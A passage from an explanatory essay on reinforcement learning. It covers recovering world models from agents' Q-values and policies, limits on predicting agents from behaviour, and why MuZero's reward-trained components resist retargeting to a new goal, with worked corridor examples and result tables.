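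Shah and colleagues tested a version of this approach on simulated agents that moved around a grid. Some agents were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and some gave in to small rewards on the way to large ones. A neural network learned how each agent planned, starting either from near-rational planning or from tasks with known rewards. Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this worsened the reward estimates far more than learning the planner improved them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the neural planners of 2019 than about the assumption.

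The theorem concerns only policies, so it also does not rule out separating beliefs from aims by looking inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, given the odds, that Bob doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he does have them. Both her aim and her belief are reversed in the second case, so she makes the same choice.

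Reading Alice's program could show which beliefs and aims she has. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But reading the program helps only if the variable labelled as an estimate from the cards is in fact one, and brains don't have labelled variables. One could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but point out that it relies on normative assumptions that people make about one another without noticing.

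### Known aims, uncertain beliefs

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, start from much more favourable assumptions. The observer knows what the agent is trying to maximize, and the agent maximizes it rationally. The agent behaves as if it used a world model, a set of equations for what causes what, to calculate the results of its decisions. It is also "grounded", which means that its world model gives the correct probabilities for the effects of every decision in the training environment. They then ask what the agent will do in a new environment.

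In their main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 to make as many patients healthy as possible. Treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so the AI prefers treatment 1. Forty per cent of patients have a certain kind of blood pressure, and among them treatment 1 always works while treatment 0 works half the time. A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone this kind of blood pressure.

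Nobody has seen how the other 60 per cent respond to either treatment after the second drug has changed their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree on everything in the training data. In one, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of the patients who take the second drug and treatment 0 works for 20 per cent. In the other, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent. The AI chooses treatment 1 if it has the first model and treatment 0 if it has the second. We cannot tell from its past behaviour which model it has.

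The observer can still put bounds on what the AI believes. Treatment 1 works for the 40 per cent whose response is known, and treatment 0 works for half of them, or 20 per cent of all patients. In the worst case for treatment 1, it fails for everyone else while treatment 0 succeeds, and its advantage is

0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

In the best case, treatment 1's advantage is (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8. Without data, it could lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The data narrow this range, but not enough for the observer to exclude either treatment. The observer could exclude treatment 0 only if treatment 1's known advantage, here 0.2, exceeded the share of patients whose response is unknown, here 0.6.

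Bellot and colleagues prove such bounds for a wide range of cases. Training in several environments can narrow them. If the AI knows that some part of the environment has changed but not how, the observer can't exclude any decision. The bounds also widen if the AI pursues its own measure of health, as a network with a mesa-objective might. If this measure counts at least 90 per cent of the healthy patients as healthy, the worst case for treatment 1 falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If there is no known link between this measure and patients' actual health, it falls to −1.

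The medical example matters for diagnosing goal misgeneralization. Two AIs can share an aim, perform equally well in training and then make opposite choices in a new environment, only because they expect different results there. A surprising choice is therefore not enough to show that an agent has acquired the wrong aim.

### Behaviour and inner structure

These results do not rule out separate beliefs and aims inside an agent. The map agent has a separate map and reward table, yet all five pairs in the table fit its walk to the food. The value agent has neither and takes the same walk, so an observer cannot tell from the walk which agent has separate parts. Bellot and colleagues likewise describe their causal models as mathematical representations of how an AI decides, and make no claim about its cognitive architecture.

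An owner who can edit the agent learns more than one who can only watch it. If she changes the entry for food from 10 to 0 and the agent then walks to the water, its planner evidently uses that entry. The edit does not rule out the reversed pair, in which the entry is a penalty and the agent skilfully seeks penalties. But she can redirect the agent without knowing which description is right, because the same entry controls where it goes under both.

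## Recovering a world model from what an agent values

The value agent in the corridor stores six Q-values and no map, but anyone who can read them and knows that the food is worth 10 and the water 5 can draw the map. Arriving at the food or the water is worth only that reward, because the trip ends there. Arriving in A is worth 9, the discount times the larger of A's two Q-values. In the same way, arriving in B is worth 8.1 and arriving in C 7.29. The Q-value for going left from B is 9, which matches only the value of arriving in A, so left leads from B to A. The Q-value for going right from B is 7.29, so right leads to C. Each of the other four Q-values also has exactly one match.

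Planning derives a policy from a world model and a reward function, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the policy and the world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) recover the world model from an agent's policy and goals. The corridor example does the same with Q-values in place of the policy. If this works more generally, even a model-free agent may have knowledge that someone could extract and use for a different aim.

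### Different worlds with the same values

The matching works because no two squares in the corridor have the same value. If the water were also worth 10, A and C would both be one step from a reward of 10. Arriving in either would be worth 9, so both of B's Q-values would be 9. Those Q-values fit the real corridor, but they also fit one in which left leads from B to C, and one in which both actions lead to A.

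*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a maze with a single goal. Under the best policy, the value of a square is γ^d, where γ is the discount and d is the number of steps to the goal. With a discount of 0.9, every square three steps from the goal has a value of 0.729, wherever it lies in the maze. The Q-values show whether an action brings the agent closer to the goal, but not which of several squares at the same distance from the goal it leads to.

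Two world models are value equivalent if they give the same values for the policies and rewards considered. The term comes from Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who define it for a set of policies and a set of functions that each assign a number to every state. For a policy π and a function v, a model predicts

T(s) = expected value of r + γ × v(s′)

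where r is the reward for the next step under π and s′ is the state it leads to. Two models are value equivalent if these predictions agree in every state, for every policy and function in the two sets. Enlarging either set can only exclude models, never admit new ones. In a world with n states and k actions, k sufficiently different policies and n sufficiently different functions exclude everything except the true model.

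*Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that a model give the right value for every policy under a single reward function. Several models usually meet this requirement, and planning with any of them yields an optimal policy for that reward. Grimm and colleagues see this looseness as an advantage, because an agent with limited capacity should not spend it on details that its planning never uses. If some feature of the world never affects the reward, such as the background of an image, a model can meet the requirement even if it is completely wrong about how that feature changes. The content of such a model is not separate from the objective, since the reward determines what the model has to get right. The model may be useless for a new reward that depends on the background.

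### One equation for each goal

Training on several goals can remove the ambiguity. Suppose an agent has learned Q-values for a number of goals g. For each state s and action a, the Bellman equation is

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × M(s′, g), with M(s′, g) = r(s′, g) + γ × V(s′, g)

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to s′, and the sum runs over all states s′. M(s′, g) is the value of arriving in s′ under goal g, which is the reward r on arrival plus the discounted value V of continuing from there. Reinforcement learning normally looks for Q in a given world, but Letcher and colleagues start with Q and solve for P. They read Q from the agent, calculate V from Q and the policy, and know r because they chose the rewards, so only the probabilities are unknown. The equation multiplies these probabilities by known numbers and adds the results, so each goal contributes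 one linear equation.

For example, suppose an action can lead to three states, which are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 under the first goal, and its Q-value is 0.5. The action may always lead to the middle state, or it may lead to either of the outer two with equal probability. A second goal, under which the same states are worth 0, 1 and 0, decides between these worlds:

| World | Probabilities of the three states | Q-value, first goal | Q-value, second goal |
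|---|---|---|---|
| Always the middle state | 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either outer state | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Any of the three | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The second Q-value is the probability of the middle state. The first equation then gives the probability of the state worth 1, and the remaining probability follows because all three add up to 1.

Observing more policies, or agents with different discounts, cannot replace observing a second goal. Suppose the three states are dead ends, where the agent stays forever and collects 1, 0.5 or 0 at every step. A higher discount multiplies all three values by the same factor, and no policy changes them, so the first two worlds in the table still produce identical Q-values. Letcher and colleagues prove that, with four or more states, worlds with this problem exist for any single reward function.

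How many goals are enough depends on how much chance there is in the world. In a finite world without chance, one goal is enough for almost every reward function. The maze is an exception because all its squares except the goal have the same reward, but adding a small random number to each square's reward almost certainly breaks the ties. In a finite world with chance events, having as many goals as states is enough, again with rare exceptions. If each action can lead to at most N states and the researcher knows which ones, N − 1 goals are usually enough, just as two goals were for three states.

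For larger problems, Letcher and colleagues use a procedure they call P-learning. It starts with a guess at the world model and adjusts it until the agent's Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation. This reverses Q-learning, which adjusts the Q-values until they fit the world. P-learning needs no further contact with the environment, but if there are too few goals, the resulting model depends partly on the initial guess.

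The extracted model also depends on the accuracy of the Q-values. In the corridor, the smallest gap between the values of two squares is 0.81, and the matching still gives the right map if each of the six Q-values is off by up to 0.2. The matching fails while the value agent is relearning. After its first trip to the spoiled food, the agent has corrected only its Q-value for going left from A. Repeating the matching at that point, with the food worth 0, gives a map on which going left from B leads back to B.

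### Maps extracted from trained agents

Letcher and colleagues tested their method on neural networks that had learned Q-values without an explicit world model. One environment, FourRooms, is a grid of 68 open squares divided by walls into four rooms. The researchers extracted a world model, used it to compute new policies, and tested them on tasks the agent had not been trained on, such as reaching a new square while avoiding unsafe ones.

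| Variant of FourRooms | Training goals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every move succeeds | 1 | Exact model, optimal policies |
| Wind turns half of all moves by 90 degrees | 4 | Return within about 1 per cent of the optimum |
| Four squares teleport the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | Return within about 0.1 per cent of the optimum |

The researchers helped the method in two of these cases. With a single goal, they added random noise to the rewards to break ties. In the windy variant, they supplied the fact that every move ends on the same square or a neighbouring one. That leaves five possible destinations, for which the theory requires four goals. In the teleporting variant, 20 goals were enough, although the general guarantee requires 68. This may be because most of its squares have no teleporter and behave predictably.

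Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, has infinitely many states, and most of the guarantees for such worlds require infinitely many goals. The agent trained on only four, each a position for its fingertip. Its Q-values were poor, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. One likely reason is that consistent errors do little harm. If the agent overestimates the value of a state and, accordingly, of every action that leads to it, the values of those actions still match the value of the state.

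Policies computed inside the extracted model were nearly optimal on three new tasks: reaching a point twice as far out as the training goals, bringing the joints to given angles, and turning them at given speeds. None of the training rewards depended directly on speed. No weighted sum of the agent's four Q-functions could solve the angle and speed tasks, so successor features based on position would have failed on them. The Q-values contained the knowledge needed for these tasks, but the agent's own policy could not use it for them.

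The most direct evidence that agents with different aims can share knowledge comes from MountainCar, a task in which a car in a valley has to build up momentum to climb a hill. The car's state consists of its position and velocity. Letcher and colleagues trained one agent to reach four positions and another to reach four velocities, then extracted a world model from each. The normalized squared error between the two models was 0.00017, while their error relative to the true dynamics was 0.0072, about 42 times as large.

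However, two models this close to each other must make nearly the same mistakes, and some of those mistakes may come from the extraction. It used the same type of network and the same settings for both agents, and started from a model in which the state barely changes. The agreement therefore probably overstates how similar the agents' own knowledge was. The two aims are also closely connected, since a car's velocity determines its next position and neither agent could predict its rewards without tracking both. A feature that affects neither aim, such as the car's colour, would not have to show up in either agent's Q-values.

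In Reacher, agents with higher returns also had more accurate extracted models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error across 42 network sizes. Larger networks may learn better Q-values, which would improve both return and model accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show that an accurate implicit model causes good performance.

Letcher and colleagues list several limits. For worlds with both chance events and continuous states, their proofs cover only agents that behave the same way whatever the goal. Their work does not cover agents that see only part of the state or agents that learn no Q-values. They have not tried the method on very large finite environments.

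### Reading the world from an agent's choices

Many agents store a policy but no Q-values. Richens and colleagues prove that a sufficiently capable policy is enough to recover a world model. In their example, a robot must either repair a machine, which takes several steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot chooses the option that is more likely to succeed, so its choice contains information about the probabilities involved.

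*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this test. In the corridor, suppose the floor is slippery, so that going left from B reaches A only 72 per cent of the time. We give the agent nine attempts and let it choose between two goals, succeeding exactly six times or exactly seven times. The goals require different first moves, so its first move reveals its choice. A competent agent chooses seven over six, and if offered seven or eight, it chooses seven again. Seven is the most likely number of successes in nine attempts only if the probability of success is between 0.7 and 0.8. We can therefore estimate that probability at 0.75 from the agent's choices, without observing how often it slips.

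The theorem of Richens and colleagues applies to a world with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the probabilities never change and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees its state completely and receives its goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For each of these goals, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

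√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with a probability of 0.5, an optimal agent and goals with 51 subgoals, the error is at most 0.1. Halving this bound takes 201 subgoals. An agent that is only half as likely to succeed as an optimal one needs 101 subgoals to guarantee an error of at most 0.1. The bound is weak for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.01, an optimal agent and 51 subgoals, it is 0.02, twice the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore have learned little about rare transitions.

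The theorem does not cover agents that are competent only at goals they must reach with their very next step. Even if such an agent is optimal, the size of the probabilities cannot be recovered from its policy. The agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, and that may be the same action whether it succeeds 60 or 90 per cent of the time. When a goal takes several steps, the agent has to weigh one probability against another.

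Competence at every goal is a demanding condition, but the proof uses only a small set of goals. The method can also work when the condition fails. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, yet the average error of the extracted models was low, and it shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences. An extension, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), shows that the result also holds for agents that act partly at random and that goals with two subgoals suffice. It also points out that if every state looks the same, an agent whose goals concern only what it observes can be optimal without knowing any of the probabilities.

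Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, because learning to achieve many long-term goals requires learning how the world works. This is convincing if it means that an agent's policy must contain information about how the world works, but not if it means that the agent must have a part that models the world. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the theorem, although no part of it makes predictions. The researchers state that they prove only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

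### Agents that know only parts of the world

The original theorem requires the same minimum performance on all goals, but real agents are better at some things than others. Lu and colleagues prove that an agent that chooses its action from its current state and goal, and is not optimal, falls below any such minimum once the goals are long enough. Suppose an agent is 1 per cent less likely than the best policy to achieve some subgoal, and a goal requires it to do so 500 times in a row. Its probability of success is then 0.99⁵⁰⁰ times that of the best policy, or less than 1 per cent of it. The original theorem remains true for a fixed goal length n, but using ever longer goals can't make the world model recovered from such an agent arbitrarily accurate.

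Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, with goals whose best possible probability of success depends only on that transition. For δ below 0.5, the error for a transition that passes the test is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With an optimal agent and 51 subgoals, this is just under 0.01, compared with 0.1 in the earlier example. In an experiment with 100 subgoals, the new bound was 0.67 per cent and the older one was 5.31 per cent.

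Certifying a transition requires knowing its true probability, or a good estimate of it from a simulator or recorded data. The agent's choices then provide a separate estimate. The method is therefore useful for auditing what an agent knows, but not for learning new facts about the world from it.

When an agent performs badly, its behaviour may be poor evidence about the world. Lu and colleagues show that one can then construct a false world model in which the same behaviour looks competent. They also note that they cannot tell whether a failure comes from bad planning or a wrong model.

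Their main demonstration used a maze with 625 states. They put a key and a door at transitions that passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that failed. The agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route, but when it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The agent planned with an explicit map that the researchers had built from random walks, so the experiment shows that the test can find the reliable parts of a known map, but not that an end-to-end policy has such a map.

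### Shared knowledge, known rewards

Together, these results make it plausible that agents with different aims often share much of their knowledge. If two agents each determine the true transition probabilities to within 0.01, their implied models differ by at most 0.02, whatever else the agents were trained to do. But this applies to agents with many goals, or with rewards that distinguish the states. An agent with one simple goal may be unable to tell two very different worlds apart when that goal doesn't require it to.

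Extraction also works only if the researcher knows the rewards. Without them, the six Q-values in the corridor fit any map. Suppose someone claims that going left from B leads to C. Arriving in C is worth 7.29 and the agent's Q-value for the action is 9, so the claim fits if the step itself earns a reward of 1.71. The same calculation gives a suitable reward for every other action and destination. An observer who knows neither the world model nor the rewards therefore cannot recover either from Q-values alone.

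Researchers usually know the rewards on which they trained an agent, and Q-values are predictions of those rewards. A policy is less certain evidence. If a network told to reach doors has instead learned to seek red objects, its choices reveal which routes lead to red objects, and someone who interprets them as attempts to reach doors could derive a false map. The theorem of Richens and colleagues excludes this case by requiring that the agent be competent at the goals it receives, which a researcher would have to check separately.

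Even a perfect extraction does not show where the knowledge is in the network. The methods query the agent for its Q-values or choices in many situations and build a model from the results. This model is separate from the agent, so editing it has no effect on the agent. The owner of the value agent could extract a map before the food spoils, set the food's reward to 0 afterwards and calculate a route to the water. She would then have a second agent that goes right, using a planner she supplied, while the original would still go left.

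## MuZero: separate parts trained for one reward

The value agent has no separate map, yet its Q-values contain enough information to draw one. MuZero, by contrast, separates knowledge from aims by design, as the map agent does. One part predicts the results of actions, and another output predicts rewards. But its designers train all the parts together for a single reward, so what MuZero learns about the world may be of little use for any other reward.

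### From AlphaZero to MuZero

MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, plays chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi. It combines a simulator, which programmers wrote to follow the rules of the game, with a neural network that learns from games AlphaZero plays against itself. For any position, the network gives a value, which predicts the result of the game, and a policy prior, which assigns a probability to each move. AlphaZero chooses a move by trying many continuations in the simulator and using the network to evaluate the resulting positions. The network's content depends on AlphaZero's aim, but the simulator's does not, since it would be just as accurate if the aim were to lose.

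*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced AlphaZero's simulator with a learned model. AlphaZero had used the rules to work out the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognize the end of the game. MuZero uses the real game only to identify the legal moves in the current position, and learns the rest from play. It matched AlphaZero's superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

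MuZero consists of three functions. The representation function turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into a hidden state, which is a set of numbers inside the network. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a value and a policy prior. In the corridor, the representation function would turn a picture of the agent in B into a hidden state. Given that state and the action "left", the dynamics function would return a reward of 0 and a new hidden state. The prediction function should give this new state a value of 10, which is the value of A.

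### How the search chooses an action

MuZero plans with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of imagined futures, with the current hidden state at the root and branches for possible actions. The tree grows through repeated simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation starts at the root and, in every state it passes through, takes the action with the highest score:

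score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here n is the number of earlier simulations that took this action from this state, and N is the number that took any action from that state. Q is the average result of those n simulations, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, or 0 if there were none. P is the action's probability under the policy prior. The factor c equals 1.25 + log((N + 19,653)/19,652), so it starts at 1.25 and reaches only 1.29 after 800 simulations. The second part of the score favours actions with a high prior and few tries. As an action is tried more, this part shrinks and the action's results count for more.

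When a simulation takes an action for the first time, the dynamics function outputs the reward and the next hidden state, the prediction function outputs that state's value and prior, and the simulation ends. Its result is the discounted sum of the rewards along the path plus the discounted value of the last state, and the search uses this result to update Q for every action on the path. The value output therefore stands in for the rewards that would come after the end of the path. After all simulations are finished, MuZero samples its real action with probabilities that depend on how often the search tried each one.

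### A loss without observations

During training, MuZero replays stretches of recorded games. It computes a hidden state from the observations at one moment, runs the dynamics function forward for five steps with the actions that the agent really took, and compares the predictions with the record. Training minimizes

Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + a penalty on large weights

where the sum runs over the starting moment and the five steps after it. The target for the reward output is the reward the agent received. The target for the policy prior is the share of simulations that the search gave to each action at that point in the game. For the value output, the target is the final result in board games. In Atari it is the rewards of the next few steps plus the value that the search calculated after them.

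No term in this sum compares a predicted observation with a real one or requires the hidden state to match the environment's true state. Schrittwieser and colleagues aim instead for a form of value equivalence. Recording information in the hidden state lowers the loss only if it helps the network predict rewards, values and the search's choices.

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined what MuZero's hidden states contain. They trained MuZero on five games together with a decoder, an additional network that reconstructs the board or screen from the hidden state. In one of the games, Gomoku, a player wins by placing five stones in a row. MuZero has no rule for when a game ends, so its search often continues after one player has won. The decoded boards became blurred in these impossible positions, but the predicted result stayed accurate for about ten more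 moves. The hidden state seems to have preserved information about who won better than information about where the stones were.

However, the information may still be present when a reconstruction fails. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks. The decoder could not recover the ball, yet the agent scored about 360 points, which would hardly be possible without tracking the ball.

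Chance events show more clearly how training for one reward can produce false knowledge. In the earlier example, an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. A correct model draws one of these states at random. Half the time it draws the state that follows, and otherwise its value is off by 1, so its average squared error is 0.5. A false model, in which the action always leads to a middle state worth 0.5, is off by 0.5 every time, so its average squared error is 0.25. Training to minimize this error therefore favors the false model. The original reward never exposes the mistake, because 0.5 is the right average, but a reward given only in the middle state would.

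In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove that losses of this kind, including MuZero's, penalize variation in the model's predictions in this way. They correct the model's part of the loss by subtracting an estimate of the variation. In the example, the two models then have the same loss, so the values still give no reason to choose the true one. MuZero's dynamics function could not represent the true model, because it always predicts a single next state. Voelcker and colleagues show that, under certain continuity assumptions, a model of this type can still predict the values correctly, but that is sufficient only for the old reward.

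### What a new goal would have to replace

The map agent's owner redirects it by changing one entry. In MuZero, the reward, value and policy outputs are heads, small output parts that draw on shared layers called the trunk. The three heads and the trunk all learned from the old reward.

Replacing only the reward head may achieve little. In board games, every reward before the last move is zero, so a search that stops earlier depends entirely on the value head for its evaluation. In the corridor, suppose the food spoils and the owner corrects the reward head but leaves the old values of 10 for A, 9 for B and 8.1 for C. Assume for simplicity that the search examines every path of a given length and chooses the best. Looking one step ahead from B, it finds 0.9 × 10 = 9 for left and 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 for right, so the agent goes left.

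Looking further ahead helps only slowly, because a path that goes back and forth between the squares still ends with an old value. After six steps such a path can be back in B, where it is worth 0.9⁶ × 9 = 4.78, more than the 4.5 for walking straight to the water. After eight steps it is worth only 3.87, so the search has to look eight steps ahead to prefer water that is two steps away. MuZero adapted poorly when van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) changed one of its rewards in *The LoCA Regret*. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) suspect that outdated values are part of the reason.

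Now suppose the owner corrects the value head as well, but not the policy prior. To keep values between 0 and 1, let the water be worth 1. From B, going right is then worth 0.9, and going left and turning back is worth 0.729. Assume that every simulation returns exactly these numbers. The old training has left right with a prior probability of 0.1. Until the search first tries right, its Q counts as 0, so its score comes from the prior alone. After 50 simulations, all of them to the left, c is 1.253 and the scores are

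left: 0.729 + 1.253 × 0.9 × √50 / 51 = 0.885

right: 0 + 1.253 × 0.1 × √50 / 1 = 0.886

The search therefore tries right for the first time in simulation 51, one more than MuZero runs for each move in Atari. A stronger prior delays it much longer:

| Prior probability of right | First simulation that tries right | Simulations before right has more tries than left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 137 |
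| 0.01 | about 2,950 | about 5,900 |

With a prior of 0.01 on going right, the better action, the search never tries it, even with the 800 simulations that MuZero runs in board games. The reward and value heads are both correct, but the search never uses them to evaluate that action. During training, MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the root, which can lead the search to try a neglected first action but does not help with those further down the tree. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, by Grill and colleagues, describes this neglect of low-prior actions in general terms.

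 That 2020 paper shows that the search approximately finds the policy with the highest expected value minus a penalty for departing from the prior.

The hidden state may be the hardest part to replace. Suppose each square has a lamp that has never affected the reward, and the new goal is to reach a square with a lit lamp. If the hidden state omits the lamps, no new head can recover that information from it. The owner would have to retrain the representation and dynamics functions, which contain the agent's knowledge of the world.

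### Why not discard the old prior?

The table suggests an easy remedy for the third problem, which is to give every action the same prior probability. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this kind of search with 30 agents trained on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of the spacecraft game Lunar Lander without chance events, and 20 on Breakout.

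They first measured how well the learned models predict rewards by comparing the discounted rewards that a sequence of actions earns in the real environment with those the model predicts from the same state. For the agent's own policy, predictions were almost exact over short horizons, but the errors grew up to the longest horizons tested (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). They then examined every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error tended to be. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave inaccurate reward predictions for the policies that the same agents learned later.

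For the planning test, He and colleagues replaced the value head with random continuations inside the model, so that the search relied on the model's own predictions. When the prior gave every action equal weight, the search had some success in Cart Pole, though much less than with the true rules, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the learned prior, enough search improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. In Cart Pole, the learned prior guided simulations towards actions for which the model's errors were smaller.

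If the goal changes, keeping the old prior steers the search away from actions that are useful only for the new goal, but removing it lets the search enter regions where the model is unreliable. The experiment did not test a change of goal directly, because all these agents were still pursuing their original reward. But it shows that a learned model can be accurate enough for one policy and too inaccurate to find another.

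Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, asked how much of MuZero's skill comes from searching at the moment of decision. They tested it on eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, Go on a small board and the control of simulated bodies. In the table, 0 is the score of an untrained policy and 100 that of the full MuZero:

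| Use of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| Both uses during training | 90.3 |
| Both uses during training, and at test time | 100 |

Search at test time made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, where a two-part pendulum must swing upright. In the other tasks, the prior had already learned most of what search could add. Schrittwieser and colleagues likewise found that a trained MuZero plays Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the prior. If most of the skill is in the prior, changing the search objective leaves most of the skill tuned to the old goal.

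A perfect model would not solve this by itself. Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents the true simulator and a breadth-first search, which expands actions in a fixed order without using the prior, and performance collapsed. In Sokoban, five steps of this search are enough to compare all five actions at the root, yet the agent did much worse than when it just followed the prior. The researchers conclude that the value head's estimates are often wrong for actions the policy rarely takes.

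### Can enough search wash out what the network learned?

A commenter on *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong* makes a serious counterargument, describing agents in the style of AlphaGo, an earlier Go program with the same basic design as AlphaZero, as combining learned heuristics with a component that maximizes reward directly. On this view, the network stores earlier search results to save time. It may have learned that capturing pieces is good, but if a capture loses the game, a deep enough search will find the loss and correct the estimate. These programs do give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make victory more certain, because their search counts wins and ignores the margin.

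Critics reply that most of the evaluation comes from the network, since few simulations reach the end of a game. If the value head has learned to track something that usually accompanies winning, such as capturing pieces, search may just make the program better at pursuing that. The two sides agree on how the program works but differ on how much real outcomes influence the network's estimates, which depends on the rules and the amount of search.

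The argument is strongest for AlphaZero. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the simulator gives the true result. With unlimited search, the tree eventually reaches the end of every relevant line of play, and the network's estimates lose their influence. If an owner programmed the simulator to count losses as wins, the search would eventually find the best way to lose, as long as the old prior gave no necessary move a probability of zero.

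A search that is guaranteed to find the best action eventually can take a very long time to do so. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analyse a chain of 20 decisions, each of which is to stop or continue. Stopping at the first decision earns 0.95, stopping at the second earns 0.90, and so on down to 0 at the last, while continuing all the way earns 1. They prove that AlphaZero's selection rule, with equal priors and a typical setting for exploration, can need more than 10²⁰⁰ simulations to find the reward of 1, whereas trying every sequence of 20 two-way choices would take about a million. The chain is designed to mislead the search, and AlphaZero's success shows that ordinary board games mislead it far less. But a guarantee that holds only with unlimited search is weak evidence of how well 800 simulations will work after a change of goal.

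With a learned model, even unlimited search offers no such guarantee, because more search brings MuZero closer to the best plan according to its model, which predicts both transitions and rewards. This matters more in some games than in others. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero's model performed as well as a perfect simulator even when the search ran about 100 times longer than in training. Guei and colleagues found that more simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, a simple game. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the number of simulations reached the thousands.

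Guei and colleagues attribute the good results in board games to averaging. Q is the mean of many value estimates, so their errors partly cancel if some are too high and others too low. Errors left over from an old reward would not cancel. A value head trained while the food was good overrates every square on the way to it, so the average is also too high.

More search can still help when evaluation is poor. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) studies planners that receive their goal as an image and score plans with a learned model. In a maze task with a small search, a successful plan was among the final candidates in 90.3 per cent of episodes, but the plan with the top score succeeded in only 56.2 per cent. In another task, Push-T, a wider search with the same scoring raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5 to 67.4 per cent, because more of the final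 candidates were plans that worked.

### Newer models of the same kind

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not removed MuZero's dependence on its reward and its own policy. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*

(2026) divides the hidden state into slots for separate objects, which might make it easier to see what the model represents. But training still relies on reward, value and policy errors, so an object that affects none of them may not be represented in the slots.

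Several of MuZero's successors make a more relevant change by adding a loss that compares the hidden state the dynamics function predicts with the one the representation function computes from the next real observation. Voelcker and colleagues explain that this lets the model learn meaningful transitions before its values are accurate, for instance where rewards are rare. It should make the model's content less dependent on the reward, but the hidden state may still omit the lamps, since a state without them can be easy to predict. Requiring the model to reconstruct observations would be a stronger demand, but when Hamrick and colleagues did so, the model became only slightly more accurate and their overall results stayed the same.

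Recent planners also still stay close to a learned policy. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) draws the actions for its search tree from the policy and keeps the tree shallow so that the model's errors do not build up. *Back on Track* (2026), which uses a world model to correct a robot's actions while it works, considers only candidates near the action that the robot's policy proposes. It does so because unusual actions take the model outside its training data, where a search can exploit the model's errors and choose plans that succeed only in the model, as He and colleagues' results also suggest. Staying near the policy reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. The restriction suits a robot that needs help with its usual task, but a new task may require the actions it excludes.

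## World models given a new reward

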